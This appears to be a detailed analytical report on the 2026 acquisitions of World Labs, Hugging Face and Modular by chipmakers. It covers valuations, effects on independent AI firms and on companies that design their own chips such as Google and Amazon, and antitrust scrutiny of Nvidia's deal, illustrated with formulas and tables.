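Any influence of Cosmos on Nvidia's chips is difficult to trace, but the benefit from the company's language-model researchers is clearer. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, announced in 2024, can calculate with 4-bit numbers, but many customers doubted that anyone could train a large model with so little precision. In 2025 Nvidia's researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model mostly in a 4-bit format called NVFP4 and reported accuracy close to that of an 8-bit version. They showed customers that an existing hardware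 feature worked and published the method, which was useful whether or not they had influenced the chip's design. AMD's MI355X also has 4-bit arithmetic, so World Labs could try something similar with a world model in 2027, long before AMD can sell a chip that the laboratory helped to design.

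## What the purchases mean for independent AI firms

If AMD is right about co-design, World Labs is worth more as part of AMD than on its own, because AMD also earns money from chip sales. A chipmaker can therefore outbid ordinary investors for some independent AI firms, meaning model or AI software companies that no chipmaker or cloud company controls.

### Selling or raising more money

World Labs never published its last valuation. *AMD拟82亿美元收购李飞飞的公司* (快刀青衣, 2026) puts it at about $5.4 billion without giving a source, though the figure is consistent with earlier press reports. Hugging Face's last completed funding round raised $235 million in August 2023. Modular raised $250 million in September 2025.

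| Company | Total raised | Valuation at last round | Price paid or agreed | Price ÷ valuation | Price ÷ money raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs | About $1.23 billion | About $5.4 billion | $8.2 billion | 1.5 | 7 |
| Hugging Face | About $0.4 billion | $4.5 billion | $11.9 billion, without retention awards | 2.6 | 30 |
| Modular | About $0.38 billion | $1.6 billion | $3.1 billion at closing | 1.9 | 8 |

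Hugging Face's price of 2.6 times its last valuation looks high mainly because that valuation was three years old. The price was 1.7 times the $7 billion that Nvidia offered in 2025. Modular's price falls to about 1.5 times its last valuation without the $700 million in shares that its executives keep only if they stay. So the chipmakers paid roughly 50% to 70% more than investors had recently thought the companies were worth.

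That is a hard offer to refuse. Suppose the owners turn down a price S and raise money instead. They give up a fraction d of the company to new investors and wait t years, with a chance p that the company succeeds and is not worthless. If they want a return of r a year for waiting, a successful company has to be worth at least:

X = S(1 + r)ᵗ / (p(1 − d))

World Labs' owners might have raised another $1 billion by selling 12% of the company. Assuming even odds of success and a required return of 20% a year for three years, the company would then have had to be worth $32 billion, almost four times AMD's offer, for them to do as well as by selling to AMD. The same assumptions give about $47 billion for Hugging Face, more than 300 times its annual revenue. The odds are only illustrative, but an owner has to be very optimistic to choose a funding round over a sale.

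A chipmaker can also supply computing for less than an AI firm would pay to buy it. AMD's gross margin is 54%, so accelerators that it sells for $1 billion cost it roughly $460 million to supply. World Labs, which said it was selling partly to get more computing, would have paid the full price as a customer. The saving is smaller when chips are scarce, because AMD could have sold the same chips to someone else.

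The three large purchase prices are a limited guide to what other independent AI firms could sell for, because many have attracted no bids. AMD paid less than a tenth as much for Silo AI as for World Labs, although Silo AI had far more staff.

### Rival chipmakers as shareholders

World Labs listed AMD, Intel, Nvidia and Samsung among its investors. World Labs (2026) confirmed in February that both AMD and Nvidia took part in its $1 billion funding round, and AMD's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), also names both. None of these sources gives the size of any stake. AMD, Nvidia and World Labs have also not disclosed what Nvidia received when World Labs was sold.

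Nvidia probably bought a few per cent of World Labs in the $1 billion round. At a valuation of $5.4 billion, the round's investors together got between 16% and 19% of the company, depending on whether the valuation included the new money. Autodesk, the design-software company, put in $200 million, and at least five other investors put in the rest.

Each $100 million that Nvidia invested at that valuation would have bought up to 1.9% of World Labs. If AMD paid all owners in proportion, that stake became about 277,000 AMD shares, worth roughly $150 million. So Nvidia probably made a profit on its rival's purchase and may have become a very small shareholder in AMD. Nvidia must file a list of its US-listed shares every quarter. The list for the end of December, due in mid-February 2027, should show any AMD shares it has kept.

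A small stake gives a rival little power over a sale. Start-up investors usually sign an agreement that obliges minority owners to sell once a specified majority approves, so Nvidia is unlikely to have had a veto. The stake is more valuable for the information it brings, because investors often receive regular accounts and some negotiate a right to hear about any bid before the company accepts it. Nobody has published the terms for World Labs or Hugging Face, but when a founder takes money from several chipmakers and one of them wants to buy the company, the others may learn of it early.

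The stakes in Hugging Face were small too. Its 2023 investors included Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, along with Salesforce, Google, Amazon and IBM. Together they bought about 5.2% of the company. At Nvidia's price, that combined stake is worth about $620 million, before any dilution since then, and AMD will get only part of it. If worse support on the site reduced AMD's sales by just 1%, AMD would lose about $250 million in gross profit a year, and a single payout is poor compensation for a recurring loss of that size.

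The 2023 round had also made Hugging Face look neutral, because several competing chipmakers each owned a small stake. The sale removes that sign of neutrality, because the other chipmakers are paid for their shares and no longer own part of the company.

### What World Labs' customers have now

World Labs sells access to its models. Marble launched with three paid tiers and a free tier that included four generated worlds, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The cheapest plan with commercial rights cost $35 a month for 25 worlds, or $1.40 each. The largest plan cost $95 a month for 75 worlds.

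Neither AMD nor World Labs said how many paying users Marble had when they announced the sale. Even 100,000 subscribers on the $35-a-month plan would bring in only $42 million a year, which AMD earns in about eight hours. AMD therefore has no need to raise Marble's prices, but it would also lose little revenue by shutting the service down.

Developers can also build Marble into their own products. World Labs' *Announcing the World API* (2026) describes an interface that takes text, pictures or video from a program and later returns a complete 3D world. If the service ended, a game studio would keep the scenes it had already exported, but a company whose customers generate new worlds every day would have to find another supplier, and its product might stop working in the meantime.

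So far World Labs has added products, most recently Atlas. In *李飞飞最新世界模型正式开放，我用它一句话造出重庆山城*, Zhang (2026) used the new web app to build a scene of Chongqing, a mountainous Chinese city, from a one-sentence prompt. The app's tools, which include Viewfinder and Chisel, generate scenes, plan camera shots and export 3D files. World Labs says Atlas's developer interface works with software such as Blender, a free 3D program.

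Marble has become less prominent. By 16 November, World Labs' home page led with Atlas, and its links sent developers to Atlas and job applicants to AMD. Marble still appeared in the gallery of users' projects. As of 21 November, the list of posts in World Labs' *Research & Insights* included no notice that Marble or its interface would close.

AMD should not be blamed for this, because World Labs had said on 1 September, almost four weeks before it announced the sale, that Atlas would power future versions of Marble. A start-up replacing its first model with a better one would probably have rearranged its website in much the same way. But developers who adopted the World API in January may have to rewrite part of their product within a year or so, and AMD now decides how much notice they get.

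Chip neutrality matters less to World Labs' customers than to users of Modular or Hugging Face. World Labs runs the models itself, and the customer receives a video or a 3D file that works on any hardware. AMD could move the whole service to its own GPUs without most users noticing.

Publishing model weights would matter much more, but World Labs' September promise of "widely accessible open models" named no model, licence or date. Atlas is accessible through an app and a developer interface, but it isn't open, so its release doesn't fulfil the promise. World Labs does have some record of openness. Its Spark software, which displays Gaussian splats in a web browser, is open source, and in April 2026 the company published a detailed account of how version 2.0 streams large scenes. But a viewer is much easier to give away than a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

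AMD could keep its promise by publishing only a small version of Atlas and reserving the best one for itself. The published model's usefulness to customers will also depend on whether it comes with instructions for Nvidia's GPUs and whether its licence allows commercial use.

Staff departures may be a bigger threat to these products than a decision by AMD to end them. In *Predictable Exodus*, Daniel Kim (2018) used US Census records to compare workers who joined a company when it bought their start-up with regular hires at similar companies. About 33% of the acquired workers left within a year, against 12% of the regular hires. World Labs would lose about 23 of its 70 people in the first year at the higher rate, compared with about eight at the lower one.

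The rate could well be lower at World Labs, where the team is to keep doing its own research (Dina, 2026, *'AI is hobbled in efficiency'*). Kim attributes the difference to the fact that acquired employees never chose the new employer. Many of World Labs' researchers had at least worked with AMD's engineers for a year. But they are also among the most sought-after people in the industry, and any of them could probably raise money for a new company.

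Partners face a different problem because they share confidential information with the firms being bought. A model builder often shows Hugging Face's engineers a new model early so that Transformers can run it on release day. Once the sale closes, Google would be showing an unreleased Gemma model to a subsidiary of Nvidia, which competes with Google in both chips and models. Google could write the code itself and publish it on release day, but with some bugs and delay. Robot makers have a milder version of this worry about World Labs, because they may send it detailed pictures of their customers' factories and its new owner, AMD, sells robot processors.

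### The firms that are still independent

World Labs was one of several well-funded companies working on world models. Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li’s physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion*, mentions two others, AMI Labs and Wayve. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, launched AMI Labs in March. Wayve, a British company, builds world models for self-driving cars and is a partner of Nvidia. Runway, which began with tools for making video, now also works on world models. Among developers of open-weight language models, Mistral in France and Reflection AI in the United States have each raised well over $1 billion.

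| Company | Main work | A recent large round | Chip companies that invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | World models | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | Nvidia, Samsung |
| Wayve | Models for driving | $1.2 billion, February 2026 | Nvidia |
| Runway | Video and world models | $315 million, February 2026 | Nvidia, AMD |
| Reflection AI | Open-weight language models | $2 billion, October 2025 | Nvidia |
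| Mistral | Language models, many of them open-weight | €1.7 billion, September 2025 | Nvidia |

Nvidia invested in all five. They remain independent because its minority stakes don't give it control, but most well-funded model developers now have ties to a chipmaker. Part of the money returns to Nvidia, since training is among these companies' largest costs and most of them train on its GPUs. Wayve has also developed its driving system around Nvidia's computer for cars.

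Mistral depends heavily on Nvidia, which is a shareholder and makes the chips that Mistral trains on. Nvidia also competes with Mistral through its Nemotron models, and if the Hugging Face deal closes, it will own the site where most developers find Mistral's open models. Nvidia has good reason to want Mistral to succeed, because popular open models increase demand for its chips. But Mistral would be in a weak position in any dispute with Nvidia.

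Some start-ups have found other suppliers. Decart, one of the two companies behind the Oasis world model, has adapted its real-time video models to Amazon's Trainium chips. This gives Decart an alternative to Nvidia but makes it more dependent on a cloud company.

All the rounds in the table came before September, so they don't reflect investors' reactions to the sales of Hugging Face and World Labs. The sales could help the remaining world-model companies, such as AMI Labs and Runway, by leaving them fewer competitors for robot makers wanting a supplier that doesn't sell chips. Those robot makers can no longer choose World Labs, and Nvidia's Cosmos was never an option.

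Independent AI firms may also have fewer buyers. Nvidia and AMD each own a world-model team now and have less need of a second. Intel, Qualcomm and Samsung don't have a comparable team, but they would have to compete with cloud companies and carmakers for a good one. An AMI Labs investor hoping for a sale like World Labs' may be counting on a bidder that has already spent its money on another team.

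AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, visited South Korea in October and met 13 local AI chip and software companies, according to Kwon. People in the industry speculated that she wanted partners for physical AI after the World Labs deal. AMD announced no specific plans, and a meeting with 13 companies at once looks more like a search for customers and partners than for an acquisition.

A company can also raise money without a chipmaker by selling shares to the public. Two Chinese developers of open-weight models, Zhipu and MiniMax, did this in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised more than $500 million each. US export controls make it hard for Chinese model companies to rely on American chipmakers anyway. For Western start-ups with little revenue, going public is probably still harder than selling the company.

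### Whether large buyers lead to more start-ups or fewer

Economists have studied this question for years, mostly in other industries, with mixed results. The case for large buyers is that the prospect of a sale encourages people to found and fund companies. In *R&D and the Incentives from Merger and Acquisition Activity*, Phillips and Zhdanov (2013) present a model in which small firms do more research when they can sell themselves to large ones, while large firms let the small ones take the early risks, and they find support for it in data on US public companies. AMD's purchase of World Labs fits the model quite well, since AMD bought a world-model team after other investors had paid for most of the early work.

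In *Big Tech platform acquisitions of start-ups and venture capital funding for innovation* (2022), Prado and Bauer examined more than 32,000 venture deals in the United States and Europe and nearly 400 start-ups that Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft bought between 2010 and 2020. After a purchase, venture funding rose in that part of the industry, but the effect faded within months.

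Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales (2020) found the opposite in *Kill Zone*. They looked only at software companies that Facebook or Google bought for more than $500 million. In the three years after a purchase, venture investment in similar start-ups fell by more than 40% relative to the rest of the software industry, and the number of deals fell by more than 20%. They argue that this happens because people hesitate to adopt a new product if they expect the dominant platform to offer the same features soon. The start-up then gains fewer users, which lowers the price it could get in a sale.

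The 2026 deals are closer in size to the purchases in this sample, but the sample contains only a handful of them, so one or two unusual markets could change the result a lot. The explanation fits Hugging Face reasonably well, since anyone who starts a rival hub has to persuade developers to leave a free site that Nvidia can subsidise almost without limit. It hardly applies to World Labs, because AMD has no dominant product that could absorb every other world model.

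Buyers sometimes shut down what they acquire. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. Buyers that already sold or were developing a similar drug were about 23% less likely to continue an acquired project than buyers that weren't. The paper estimates that 5% to 7% of the acquisitions were made mainly to eliminate a future competitor.

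None of the three large purchases looks like one of these. AMD had no world model to protect, and Qualcomm had little to gain from shutting down a compiler that made its chips easier to use. Nvidia would have had a stronger motive if it had bought World Labs, because it already had its own world model, Cosmos.

The optimistic reading seems more convincing for model laboratories. World-model companies can sell to many kinds of buyer, and several can exist at once. Researchers who leave AMD can start new ones, and investors who saw World Labs' price rise by half in seven months will probably fund them.

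Neutral tools such as compilers and hubs are different because they become valuable when nearly everyone uses them. There is usually room for only one or two of each, and chipmakers most want to buy the one that succeeds. New companies may well appear after each sale, but their customers will expect them to sell too. A developer who left Hugging Face for a new hub because of Nvidia would want to know who might own the new one in three years.

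Some projects protect their neutrality by belonging to a non-profit foundation. Meta handed PyTorch to one in 2022, with AMD, Google and Nvidia among the companies on its board, and vLLM joined the same foundation in 2025. No chipmaker can buy either project outright, but it could hire the maintainers or buy a company that employs them. Several of vLLM's creators founded such a company, Inferact, which raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of about $800 million. Founders who give their project to a foundation give up most of the kind of payout that Hugging Face's owners are about to receive, so the sales of 2026 have made this neutrality considerably more expensive.

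## What the purchases mean for chip customers that design their own chips

Neutral projects such as PyTorch are especially useful to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, which design their own accelerators. Their chips compete with Nvidia's and AMD's, but outside developers mostly use the custom chips through software that other companies maintain. All five are also large customers of Nvidia, AMD or both.

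### Where their chips stand

Google is the furthest along. It has used TPUs in its own data centres since 2015 and rented them out through its cloud since 2018. In the second quarter of 2026 it began delivering whole TPU systems to customers' data centres, though it expects most of the revenue from them in 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, counted more than 100 significant TPU customers in October. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, also reports that Oracle and Crux AI will offer the systems. Fortune (2025) reported a December 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that about five million TPUs would be sold in 2027 and seven million in 2028, mostly for Google and its cloud.

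Early in 2026 Amazon reported that it had received 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. Anthropic was using a single cluster of more than 500,000 of them to train Claude. By the summer Amazon put the annual revenue rate of its chips business above $25 billion, including its Graviton general-purpose processors. Customers have committed to spend more than $225 billion on Trainium, according to Converge Digest. In October Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company would make capital investments of $220 billion this year and was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). At that pace Amazon installs about 2.25 million AI chips a year, presumably including those it buys from Nvidia.

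Microsoft has deployed fewer of its own chips. Microsoft (2026) introduced Maia 200, a chip for inference, in January. By the spring it was running in data centres in Iowa and Arizona, where Microsoft reported that it produced over 30% more tokens per dollar than the newest other chips the company used. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company would still buy from Nvidia and AMD, according to Inside Telecom's *Microsoft Launches Maia 200 Chips to Cut Costs*.

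Meta uses its MTIA chips mainly to rank posts and advertisements. At the end of 2025, the versions meant for training AI models were not ready, and only Google and Amazon had widely deployed their own training chips, according to The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators*.

OpenAI announced its first chip, an inference chip called Jalapeño, in June 2026. It did the core design itself and worked with the chip company Broadcom on the rest. OpenAI (2026) reports that the chip went from design to production in nine months, with help from OpenAI's own models. Large-scale use was due to begin late in 2026, and Microsoft was likely to buy 40% of the chips, according to The Decoder. OpenAI (2025) plans to deploy 10 gigawatts of its own accelerators by the end of 2029.

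### Why they need other companies' software

A company that designs its own chip needs little shared software if it also decides what runs on the chip. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs with its own framework and compiler. Amazon runs most of Bedrock, a service that gives companies access to many models, on Trainium2. Amazon's engineers have already adapted the models to the chip, so Bedrock customers can send prompts and receive answers without dealing with it.

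A customer that rents the chips directly usually brings a PyTorch program, which may load its model through Transformers and serve it with vLLM. If these tools work badly on a TPU or Trainium, the customer has to fix them or rent Nvidia GPUs instead. DeMichillie (2026), in *Maia 200 Aims to Lower AI Inference Costs*, considers Microsoft's chip most useful to companies that run their own models. These companies are likely to bring PyTorch programs, so Microsoft supports PyTorch and Triton on Maia.

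Google's experience shows that even a large chip designer can't dictate which tools developers use. Jassy said in October that people had once expected Google's framework, TensorFlow, to dominate, but that PyTorch is now much bigger (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). Developers moved to PyTorch, which began at Meta, even though Google had the leading framework and the best-known custom chip. Nvidia could lose Hugging Face's users in a similar way, but that might happen too slowly to help a new chip, which may have only two or three years to find customers. TensorFlow's decline took several years.

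Shared software will become more important as the companies sell their chips more widely, because a designer has less control over the software around a chip that runs in somebody else's data centre. Jassy said Amazon intended to offer Trainium outside its own cloud at the end of 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's account of the October call.

### The same software cost on 50,000 chips and on a million

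Suppose a chip designer employs 400 engineers, at $500,000 each a year, to keep frameworks, kernels and popular models working on its chip. This costs $200 million a year, however many chips it has. Suppose also that each custom chip saves $6,000 a year compared with an Nvidia accelerator. If the common tools begin to favour Nvidia, the designer has to do more of the work itself, which costs another $100 million a year.

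| Per chip, per year (illustrative) | 50,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Saving before software costs | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Software at $200 million a year | $4,000 | $200 |
| Saving left | $2,000 | $5,800 |
| Software at $300 million a year | $6,000 | $300 |
| Saving left | $0 | $5,700 |

The number of chips at which a custom design breaks even is:

N = F / s

F is the yearly software cost and s is the yearly saving per chip. N rises from about 33,000 chips when the tools are neutral to 50,000 when they favour Nvidia. A small designer could therefore lose its reason for making a chip, while the extra engineers would barely affect a large one.

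But the large designer may rent chips to outside customers. If customers who rent 5% of its million chips insisted on Nvidia GPUs instead, it would lose the $6,000 saving on each of 50,000 chips, or $300 million a year, three times what it would spend on the additional engineers.

Google and Amazon are in this second position. They have more than enough chips to justify their own software teams, but they also have the most outside customers. OpenAI is less exposed because it can adapt its own models to Jalapeño. Its first gigawatt would power about 670,000 chips, assuming each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. The companies most at risk are those still deciding whether to make an accelerator, and perhaps Microsoft while it has few Maia chips.

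### Support for TPUs and Trainium on Hugging Face

Nvidia doesn't own Hugging Face yet, so any harm to custom chips from its ownership is still a prediction. Hugging Face maintains the libraries Optimum Neuron, which adapts Transformers models to Trainium, and Optimum TPU. Through 2025 it released new versions of Optimum Neuron regularly, but far fewer of Optimum TPU. It also dropped its JAX models, though Google was supporting the TPU version of vLLM.

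TPU users were therefore getting less attention from Hugging Face well before Nvidia made its offer. If Optimum TPU falls further behind after the sale, that will be weak evidence of Nvidia's intentions. A sudden drop in work on Optimum Neuron would be more suspicious, particularly if Amazon were still offering fixes and Hugging Face took longer to accept them.

Huang promised to keep supporting other accelerators, which in principle includes custom chips, but he did not name either library or commit to a level of staffing. Both libraries are open source, so Amazon and Google could maintain their own copies at a cost that is small for companies of their size.

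The damage would probably be limited to less prominent models. Amazon already offers popular models to its customers itself, and Amazon (2026) lists the Chinese open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 among its recent additions to Bedrock. But Hugging Face's staff or volunteers may be the only people who would adapt a small laboratory's unusually designed model to Trainium. If they didn't, a researcher who wanted to use the model soon would choose an Nvidia GPU, even if Trainium would have been cheaper.

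### Compilers that belong to a chip seller

Qualcomm's ownership of Modular has not visibly hurt custom chips so far, and Modular's plans now include Trainium and TPUs.

Google and Amazon don't depend on Modular, because each has its own compiler. Kurian describes a TPU system as hardware, system software and compilers sold together. If Qualcomm later neglected Modular's support for their chips, they would lose an extra way for developers to use those chips, but their existing customers could carry on.

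A company designing its first accelerator has more to lose. A portable compiler could save it much of the $200 million in the example, but, like AMD, it would have to either show an unreleased chip to Qualcomm's subsidiary or adapt Modular's open code itself and hire the compiler engineers it had hoped to do without.

### What customers will tell a supplier that builds models

A customer that wants a future chip to suit its models has to describe those models to the chipmaker years before releasing them. Google, which makes the Genie world models, has good reason not to share plans for its next one with AMD now that AMD owns World Labs. Customers have less reason to withhold plans for language models from AMD, because World Labs doesn't make them, than from Nvidia, which competes with its Nemotron models.

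Model companies buy computing from competitors when the chips are good enough. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs, even though Claude competes with Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic have each committed to using multiple gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, although Amazon also develops models. So AMD is unlikely to lose many orders just because it owns World Labs.

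AMD could lose information, though. A customer can use a finished chip without revealing much about its next model, but helping to design one requires sharing far more. OpenAI and Meta buy far more chips than World Labs ever could, so if either became more guarded, AMD might learn less in total than before the purchase. There is no public sign of this yet. AMD's agreements with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all date from before September 2026, so they aren't evidence of how willing customers are to share plans with AMD now. Joint work on the generation after the MI450 will be a better test.

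### How AMD ties customers in without buying them

AMD has used supply agreements and shares to build lasting relationships with three of the largest buyers of computing power. Two of them, OpenAI and Meta, design their own chips. The third, Anthropic, already uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

| Customer | Size of agreement | Planned start | Equity | Technical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
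| OpenAI (October 2025) | 6 gigawatts | Second half of 2026 | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares | Several generations of chips |
| Meta (February 2026) | Up to 6 gigawatts | Second half of 2026 | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares | Custom GPU and shared product plans |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Up to 2 gigawatts | First half of 2027 | AMD to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic | Claude helps to develop ROCm |

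The warrants work as a discount that grows with each purchase. The first part of Meta's warrant vests when AMD has shipped one gigawatt of chips (AMD, 2026). Meta must also meet technical and commercial milestones before it can exercise the warrant. The last part of OpenAI's warrant vests only if AMD's share price reaches $600.

Spread evenly over six gigawatts, each warrant comes to about 27 million shares per gigawatt. Those shares were worth $4.4 billion when AMD signed with OpenAI, at about $165 each. They are worth $14.6 billion at roughly $547, the share price at which AMD paid for World Labs. AMD's executives have put the revenue from a gigawatt in the "double-digit billions", so OpenAI and Meta could get back a large part of what they spend. AMD's other shareholders would pay for this through dilution. Both warrants allow the holder to use other chips, but make it expensive to stop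 buying from AMD partway through.

Meta's agreement also gives it some of the benefits of a custom chip without paying for the whole design. The first gigawatt is to use a version of the MI450 that AMD has adapted to Meta's workloads. This also helps AMD keep a sale it might otherwise have lost to Meta's own MTIA chips.

In the Anthropic deal, by contrast, AMD invests money and receives a stake. AMD (2026) describes a multi-year project in which the two companies will use Claude to speed up work on ROCm and tune programs for AMD's GPUs. Improvements to ROCm can also help AMD's smaller customers, which was part of the reason AMD bought Nod.ai. Anthropic gets more computing capacity and keeps what its compute chief, Tom Brown, calls a "diversified range of hardware".

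### Do custom chips explain the purchases?

Chipmakers may have bought AI software and model companies in 2026 because their customers were designing their own chips. The order of events roughly fits, since Google's TPU came first, then Trainium, Maia and MTIA, and then the three large acquisitions. But TPUs had existed for a decade by then, so custom chips alone can't explain why Nvidia wanted Hugging Face in 2026.

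Selling custom chips to outsiders is a more plausible trigger. Jassy estimated in the spring that Amazon's chips business would earn $50 billion a year if it sold its products as an independent chipmaker does, according to Converge Digest. That is about a quarter of what Nvidia would take in from hyperscale customers in a year at its summer rate. Google was also starting to put TPUs in customers' own buildings, where Nvidia had faced little competition from custom chips. Hugging Face would bring Nvidia closer to many of the companies that Google and Amazon now hope to reach.

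That makes the explanation reasonable for Nvidia but doesn't prove it. Huang's stated reason, that open models create demand for computing, would have justified the purchase even if no other company had made a chip. Nvidia's hyperscale revenue was also still very high when it agreed to the deal. It may have been preparing to lose customers it hasn't lost yet, but only its internal discussions could show how much this influenced the decision.

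The explanation fits AMD poorly. Companies that design their own chips to depend less on Nvidia often buy more from AMD for the same reason, as OpenAI and Meta have done. AMD's ownership of World Labs gives neither company much reason to cancel a custom chip. The warrants and Meta's special GPU address the threat from custom chips far more directly.

Qualcomm had few data-centre customers to lose, but it has been losing Apple, which now designs its own modems for iPhones. That loss helped push Qualcomm towards data centres, where it needed software like Modular's. Because Apple's modems are phone chips, this is not evidence that TPUs or Trainium caused the purchase.

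Customers' reasons for designing their own chips suggest that the high profits on accelerators and the benefits of co-design would probably have drawn them into chips, and chipmakers into models, even if neither group had been reacting to the other. Amazon expects Trainium, at full scale, to save it tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending and to give it an operating margin on inference several percentage points higher than other companies' chips would. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) describes OpenAI as seeking more capacity, lower costs and less dependence on Nvidia. OpenAI also wants to build what it has learned from its models into its hardware, the reverse of AMD's argument for buying World Labs.

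### What the chip designers can do

The five companies can protect themselves better than most users of shared software. They can keep their own copies of open-weight models, maintain their own versions of the libraries, and improve PyTorch directly. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Google was working with Meta on TorchTPU, a project to make PyTorch run better on TPUs. This would reduce the work each new TPU customer has to do, whoever owns Hugging Face.

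Their behaviour since the summer doesn't suggest a break with the chipmakers. Amazon's October results list Nvidia and Qualcomm among the companies that had signed new agreements with its cloud since late July. These agreements may be unrelated to Hugging Face or Modular, but they show that Amazon is still willing to do business with both owners. While accelerators are scarce, it also has good reason to avoid a quarrel with Nvidia, its largest outside supplier of them.

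AI-written software could help companies new to chip design most. OpenAI used its own models to speed up Jalapeño, and Anthropic has had Claude write kernels for AMD's GPUs. If AI cut the annual software cost in the example from $200 million to $50 million, a custom chip would break even at about 8,300 units instead of 33,000. More companies could then afford to design one, and a chipmaker would gain less from owning the software tools those companies would otherwise have needed.

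## How competition authorities are examining the purchases

Google and Amazon can maintain their own software if a chipmaker neglects the tools it has bought, but smaller chip companies and their customers mostly can't, so they depend more on competition authorities. AMD and Qualcomm completed their large purchases within weeks. Nvidia, which dominates the accelerator market, is taking longer to complete its purchase of Hugging Face.

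### The Justice Department's questions

On 28 October 2026 Reuters reported that Justice Department officials were asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". They also asked whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals, as Stan recounts. Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. CNBC confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions, according to EconoTimes.

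The inquiry is part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. Officials have looked at Nvidia's purchases of the scheduler companies SchedMD and Run:ai, its licence from Groq and its investments in other companies. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) describes a sharp rise in Nvidia's spending on shares of its partners and customers in the fiscal year that ended in January.

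Officials have also asked whether Nvidia pressured customers by offering bigger chip allocations to those who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. A court would judge that allegation mainly under monopoly rules rather than merger rules. But proof of it would strengthen a case against the Hugging Face deal, because it would show that Nvidia had already used its position in one product to sell another. No such proof is public, and 鲍 notes that an investigation need not lead to a lawsuit.

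Nvidia declined to comment to Reuters, though it still promises that Hugging Face will support other companies' chips and clouds. The Justice Department also declined, but its spokesperson said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. This is probably a stock phrase rather than a hint that the department will allow the deal, since it answered questions about Groq in September with a similar line about affordability.

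### What has happened since October

In the United States, companies normally have to notify the government of a purchase worth more than about $130 million and then wait 30 days before completing it. Officials who need longer can issue a "second request" for documents and data. The companies can't close the deal until they have answered it, which often takes months.

*輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) reports that the Justice Department had announced neither a second request nor a formal challenge by 29 October. No report of either followed in November. This is weak evidence that there was no second request, because the government doesn't publish them and the public usually learns of them from the companies. If Nvidia notified the government in September, the first 30 days ended by late October. Nvidia may then have withdrawn its notice and refiled to give officials more time,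 or it may have received a second request. It may also have notified the government later than September. Nvidia forecast that the deal would close in the first half of 2027, which suggests that it expected a long review from the start.

Nvidia's quarterly filing might have settled the matter, but *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia missed the filing deadline after finding serious weaknesses in its internal controls.

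No European Union review is publicly known either. Hugging Face's annual revenue of about $150 million is probably too low to trigger an automatic one, because EU rules require at least two of the companies in a deal to have substantial sales in Europe. However, Germany and Austria can review a purchase based on its price, and Italy can call in a smaller deal and refer it to the European Commission, as it did with Run:ai. France is already investigating Nvidia in a separate antitrust case.

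British law also allows a review when one company is very large and the other has little revenue, as long as the smaller one has a connection to the UK. China's regulator can review deals below its normal thresholds too.

### Ability, incentive and effect

Unlike a merger between direct competitors, a vertical acquisition doesn't remove a competitor, so authorities need a more detailed account of how it could do harm. They usually ask whether the buyer could foreclose its rivals, whether doing so would be profitable, and whether customers would end up worse off, and a case requires all three.

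A buyer's ability to foreclose rivals depends on whether they need what it would control, which varies across Hugging Face's functions. Nvidia couldn't stop AMD's customers from obtaining an open-weight model, since they could get a copy elsewhere. But it could delay AMD support in Transformers or change the default routing of inference requests. An authority would probably find some ability to foreclose, but much less than if the site held the only copy of each model.

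The usual test of incentive compares the profit the buyer would risk with the profit it could gain. Hugging Face has so little revenue that a simple comparison is almost meaningless. Suppose, generously, that it could turn $120 million of its $150 million in revenue into profit. NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October, so it could replace that profit by selling another $160 million of accelerators a year. Its data-centre revenue that quarter was $107.6 billion, which means it sells that much in a little over three hours.

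But Nvidia also has chip sales to lose. If developers left Hugging Face, some might use fewer open models or move to another maker's chips. A better estimate of Nvidia's yearly gain is:

Gain = m(aR − bcS) − bP

Here R is the value of rivals' yearly accelerator sales that depend on good support from Hugging Face, and a is the share of those sales that moves to Nvidia. S is the value of Nvidia's own sales that depend on the site, b is the share of users who leave, and c is the share of the related sales that Nvidia loses when they leave. P is Hugging Face's profit, and m is Nvidia's gross margin.

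The table compares a ban on rivals' chips with a delay in supporting them. It assumes that R is $20 billion, S is $40 billion and c is 25%. None of these figures is public.

| Per year (illustrative) | Ban on rivals' chips | Delayed support |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' sales that move to Nvidia (a) | 10% | 2% |
| Users who leave (b) | 30% | 1% |
| Gross profit gained on chips | $1,496 million | $299 million |
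| Gross profit lost on chips | $2,244 million | $75 million |
| Hugging Face profit lost | $36 million | $1 million |
| Net result for Nvidia | Loss of $784 million | Gain of $223 million |

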